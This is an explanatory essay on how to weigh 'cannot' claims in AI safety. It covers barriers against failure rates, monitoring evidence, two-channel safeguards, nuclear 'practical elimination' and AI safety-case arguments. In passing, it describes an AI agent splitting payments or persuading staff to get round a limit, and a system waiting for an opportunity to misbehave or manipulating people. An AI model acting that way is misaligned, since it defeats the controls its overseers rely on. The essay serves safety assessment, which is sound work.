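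P(X | not A) is usually the hardest number to estimate, but AI developers have an advantage over physicists because they can switch a barrier off in a test and count how often X occurs, as Huang and Ontañón did with their action mask. Such a test shows what would happen if the whole barrier failed in an ordinary way. It is less informative about an attacker who looks for a small gap and uses it on every attempt.

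### Why the doubt has to be above zero

Lewis defended regularity by pointing out that someone who gives a claim probability zero can never learn that it is true. This matters for barriers because evidence that a barrier has failed is often ambiguous.

Suppose a barrier is meant to stop an agent from sending data outside a company. An assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the barrier is unsound, in which case it would let data out once in 1,000 queries. The monitoring software wrongly reports a leak once in a million queries. If the first query triggers a report, that report is about 1,000 times as likely with an unsound barrier as with a sound one. The odds that the barrier is unsound therefore rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. If the second query also triggers a report, the probability rises to about 99.99%.

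An assessor who started with a probability of zero would have to attribute the report to an error in the monitoring software both times, and would have to keep doing so even after the hundredth report.

A clean record can lower the doubt in the same way. After 3,000 queries without a leak or a report, the 1% falls to about 0.05%. But this assumes an unsound barrier would fail on ordinary queries. If it fails only when someone changes a setting, 3,000 queries under the old setting barely reduce the doubt.

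### A barrier and a failure rate over a million queries

Suppose a developer can use either of two safeguards. The first is a barrier that makes a harmful event impossible if it works as designed, but it has a 1% chance of being unsound, in which case the event happens in 1 in 1,000 queries. The second is further training, after which each query independently has a one in a million chance of causing the event.

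Over n queries, the chance of at least one event is 1% · (1 − 0.999^n) with the barrier and 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n with the training.

| Queries | Barrier: chance of any event | Barrier: expected events | Training: chance of any event | Training: expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 100 | 99.995% | 10 |

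The barrier always has ten times as many expected events as the training. Yet over a million queries it is far less likely to allow any event, because its 10 expected events are the average of a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about 1,000. With ten times the traffic, the barrier's chance of allowing any event stays near 1%, while the training is almost certain to allow at least one.

The better safeguard depends on the harm. If a single event would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one event matters most, and the barrier is better for any service with much more than 10,000 queries. If each event does a separate, limited harm, such as exposing one customer's address, the expected number of events matters more, and the training is better.

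Monitoring can reverse the second conclusion. If staff notice the first event and shut the service down, at most one can occur, so the expected number of events equals the chance of any event. Over a million queries, that is 0.01 for the barrier and 0.63 for the training. If staff notice that the barrier has failed only after about 100 events, the expected number for the barrier is about 1.

The comparison so far is unfair to the barrier in one respect, because it treats the one-in-a-million rate as certain. That rate also depends on assumptions that could be wrong. The test queries may have been unrepresentative, or the program that judged the answers may have missed some failures. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a mistake, and the true rate would then be 1 in 1,000. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one event with the training rises only from 63% to 64%, but the expected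 number of events rises from 1 to 11. The chance of a mistake in the test now accounts for most of the expected harm, and lowering the measured rate to one in a billion would still leave about 10 expected events.

### A channel that may be perfect

Developers can also use both safeguards at once. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out when the two probabilities may be multiplied. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so regulators required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it is at least plausible that its design has no faults.

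Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels is a mistake. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million demands. But some demands are harder than others, and if both channels fail on exactly the same hard demands, they fail together once in 1,000. Two language models used as filters could easily have this problem, since a strangely worded request may confuse both.

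Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by replacing the second channel's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect. They call a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is used. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fact about B as a whole, so a failure of A on one demand is no evidence about it once p_A and p_B are known. Even if we assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, we therefore get

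P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A · p_B.

With p_A = 1 in 1,000 and p_B = 1%, the limit is 1 in 100,000. As with the barrier in the table, which has the same numbers, this limit is an average that doesn't show the two possibilities behind it. There is a 99% chance that the system never fails and a 1% chance that it may fail once in 1,000 demands.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a single misunderstanding could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for shared causes of failure, which gives a limit of approximately C + P_A · P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own probabilities. They suggest 10^−5 as a cautious value for C. With the other values unchanged, the total is 2 in 100,000, and improving both channels a hundredfold would only halve it. British assessors often reject any claimed failure probability below about 10^−4 or 10^−5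 for much the same reason.

A backup can fail because of a mistake it shares with the main system, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault stopped it from sending commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and by its criteria they hadn't. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The designers' mistake about what counts as a healthy computer had affected both the fuel control and the fuel warning.

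An AI agent that makes payments could have the same two-channel design. Channel A is a language model trained to refuse fraudulent payments, and channel B is a short program that blocks every payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. Engineers can examine the whole program and perhaps prove that it does what they intend. A learned filter would be a poor choice for channel B, because it almost certainly makes some mistakes, and a single failure in testing would disprove the claim that it is perfect.

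The product is also much less useful against an attacker, because p_A describes random demands. An attacker who has found a prompt that always deceives the language model raises p_A to 1. Only the program then provides protection, and the limit is p_B, or 1% in the example.

Adding a channel can also increase false alarms, because either channel can stop the system. If the approved list is out of date, the program blocks legitimate payments, and somebody may be tempted to turn the program off.

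In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend guards of this kind for systems that contain AI. They think engineers cannot understand learned components well enough to be confident that the components have no faults, and they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. Testing alone cannot provide the assurance that aviation requires, because engineers would have to test for about 115,000 years to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

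A short test can support a much longer prediction of failure-free operation if engineers are already confident that the system has no faults. With no other information, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who are already 95% confident that the system has no faults can expect another 10n. At that level of confidence, the chance of ever seeing a failure is at most 5%, however long the system runs, but that is still far too high if the failure would be a catastrophe.

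Simple guards are not always available. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians needs machine learning to recognise them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards must contain AI, and suggest surrounding those with simpler guards. A possibly perfect channel is therefore a realistic aim for a payment limit or a torque limit, but not for a rule against deceiving people.

### What "practically eliminated" covers

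Nuclear engineers use one term for both kinds of safety claim. *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, concerns sequences of events that could release so much radioactive material, or release it so early, that measures to protect the public would not be enough. Designers must "practically eliminate" each sequence by showing that it is "physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise".

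According to the guide, physical impossibility is preferable, but designers can show it only in very specific cases. The laws of nature have to rule out the sequence, and the demonstration may not rely on active components or on anything an operator does. A token mask would hardly meet that standard, since it works only as long as software applies it at every step. A robot arm with a one-metre reach, bolted to the floor three metres from a walkway, might meet it for the claim that the arm cannot hit people on the walkway.

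For the other route, designers must support a low calculated probability with an analysis of the engineering and the physical processes. A plant that meets a numerical target may still need further protection if adding it is reasonably practicable. The guide also calls for adding up the probabilities of all the sequences. This matters for AI systems that can cause the same harm in many ways, because 100 ways with a probability of one in a million each have a combined probability of about one in 10,000.

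The advantage of a single term is that designers have to list every unacceptable sequence and deal with each one somehow, even the ones they cannot prove impossible. The disadvantage is that someone who reads only that a sequence has been "practically eliminated" cannot tell which kind of claim the designers made. A claim based on careful welding and regular inspections gets weaker as soon as the inspections stop, while changes in staff or maintenance don't affect a claim based on a law of nature.

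The phrase "with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely" also contains two probabilities, one for how often the sequence would occur and one for how sure the assessors are of that frequency. Practical elimination doesn't replace emergency planning. The guide requires designers to plan for a melted core even if they consider one very unlikely.

### How safety cases divide the work

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI by having a developer argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The threshold should be lower for worse catastrophes. The paper distinguishes four kinds of argument.

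| Argument | Claim | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Better prompts, tools or training bring out an ability the tests missed |
| Control | The system could not cause one with the present safeguards | Someone finds or creates a way around the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Rare inputs, or conditions unlike those in the tests |
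| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | The advisers are mistaken or untrustworthy |

The first two are worded as claims of impossibility, but usually neither amounts to architectural impossibility. An inability argument typically has six premises: (1) a red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified ways of causing a catastrophe; (2) it has designed test tasks that anyone using those methods would need to be able to do; (3) the system fails these tasks even after training on them; (4) that training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has; (5) the system will not acquire the ability later; and (6) the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers.

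If an assessor is 99% sure of each of the six premises and treats them as independent, the argument has about a 94% chance of being sound. To keep the overall risk of catastrophe below a threshold of 0.1%, the risk if the argument is unsound must be below about 1.7%. That may well be true of a weak system, but the developer has to argue for it, because the premises don't establish it.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data supports an inability argument, and isolating a system from the internet supports a control argument. A control argument has to show that the safeguards would hold even if some copies of the system and some users tried their best to cause a catastrophe. A developer who considers such an attempt very unlikely still has to plan for it, much as nuclear designers have to plan for a melted core.

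A trustworthiness argument is explicitly about what the system will do. Clymer and colleagues see two main difficulties. First, the system may meet inputs that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Second, conditions may change after release, for instance because users together try harder than the testers did to get around the safety training. A system might also be waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Even a very large number of good answers would then be weak evidence, since the system would give the same answers until the opportunity came.

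Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, and later on trustworthiness and deference. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes a similar forecast for attacks in which an AI system manipulates people. It predicts that inability and control arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because both require the system's abilities to stay below some level. A red team cannot show that staff would resist a manipulator as skilled as the red team itself.

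This forecast is convincing for safeguards that depend on people, but it doesn't apply equally to every barrier. If a program correctly blocks payments above £100, a more capable agent cannot make it approve one for £101. But the agent may be able to split the money into many small payments or persuade an employee to raise the limit. So even when a safeguard excludes an output, greater ability weakens the inference that it also excludes the harm.

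Clymer and colleagues give examples of claims that a safety case might contain, and the grounds for these claims can differ. "AI system weights won't leave the server" might rest on a physical barrier, if the server had no outgoing connection, or only on a record of good security. "AI system weights are secure from human actors" depends on how capable thieves are compared with the people guarding the weights, so it can be at most very probable. "Companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service" is a prediction about behaviour. Nothing makes a violation impossible, and the likelihood of one rises with each additional company.

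Developers may also use "cannot" to describe their own knowledge. If a developer announces that it "cannot rule out" that its new model has a dangerous ability, it is describing its evidence, not what the architecture permits. The phrase also gives no probability, since an assessor who thinks the chance is 2% could use the same words as one who thinks it is 60%. A developer that says this has no adequate inability argument, and needs to show that the system is safe even if it has the ability.

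### Four misreadings

People who mix up the two kinds of claim tend to make one of four mistakes.

| Misreading | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare read as impossible | "It gave no dangerous answer in 10,000 tests, so it can't" | The assessor ignores heavier use, new wordings and further training |
| Possible read as expected | "Nothing rules this output out, so it will happen" | Negligible risks get the same attention as serious ones |
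| Observed failure read as inability | "It failed the task every time, so it isn't able to do it" | Safeguards are missing when someone finds a better method |
| A barrier read as an average rate | "We are 99% sure of the barrier, so 1% of attacks will succeed" | The assessor plans for the wrong number of events |

The rule of three guards against the first mistake. To avoid the third, Clymer and colleagues recommend training the system on the task before concluding that it cannot do it. If the system still fails after supervised fine-tuning on good examples, they consider this strong evidence of inability, at least for the methods shown in the examples.

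The second mistake can look like caution. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. In an AI system, softmax gives some dangerous text a positive probability, which is a reason to estimate that probability. If the estimate is 10^−300 for every realistic prompt, the remaining worry is that the estimate is wrong, and this needs separate evidence, such as a jailbreak that worked on a similar model.

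The fourth mistake works in both directions. In the worked comparison, someone who mistook the 1% doubt for a leak rate would expect 10,000 events in a million queries, while the true number is almost certainly either zero or about 1,000. Someone who used only the average would expect ten events, budget for ten, and be unprepared for 1,000. They might also conclude from a first year without events that they had been lucky, although there would never be any events if the barrier were sound.

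### Questions to ask of any "cannot"

An assessor who reads that a system cannot do something should ask:

- What exactly is excluded? It may be one string, one action or every route to a certain harm.
- What excludes it: the architecture, the trained weights, the decoding rule or the surrounding software? Who is able to change that part, and would anyone notice if they did?
- Which inputs does the claim cover, and does it still hold if an attacker chooses them?
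- If the claim is about an ability, how hard did the testers try to bring that ability out, and how much harder might others try?
- What has to be true of the outside world, and when did somebody last check it?
- How likely is the argument to be wrong, and how often would the event happen if it were?
- How many events would occur before anyone stopped the system?
- Could one mistake disable this safeguard and its backup together?
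- What observation would lead the developer to withdraw the claim? If there is none, the developer has given its failure a probability of zero.
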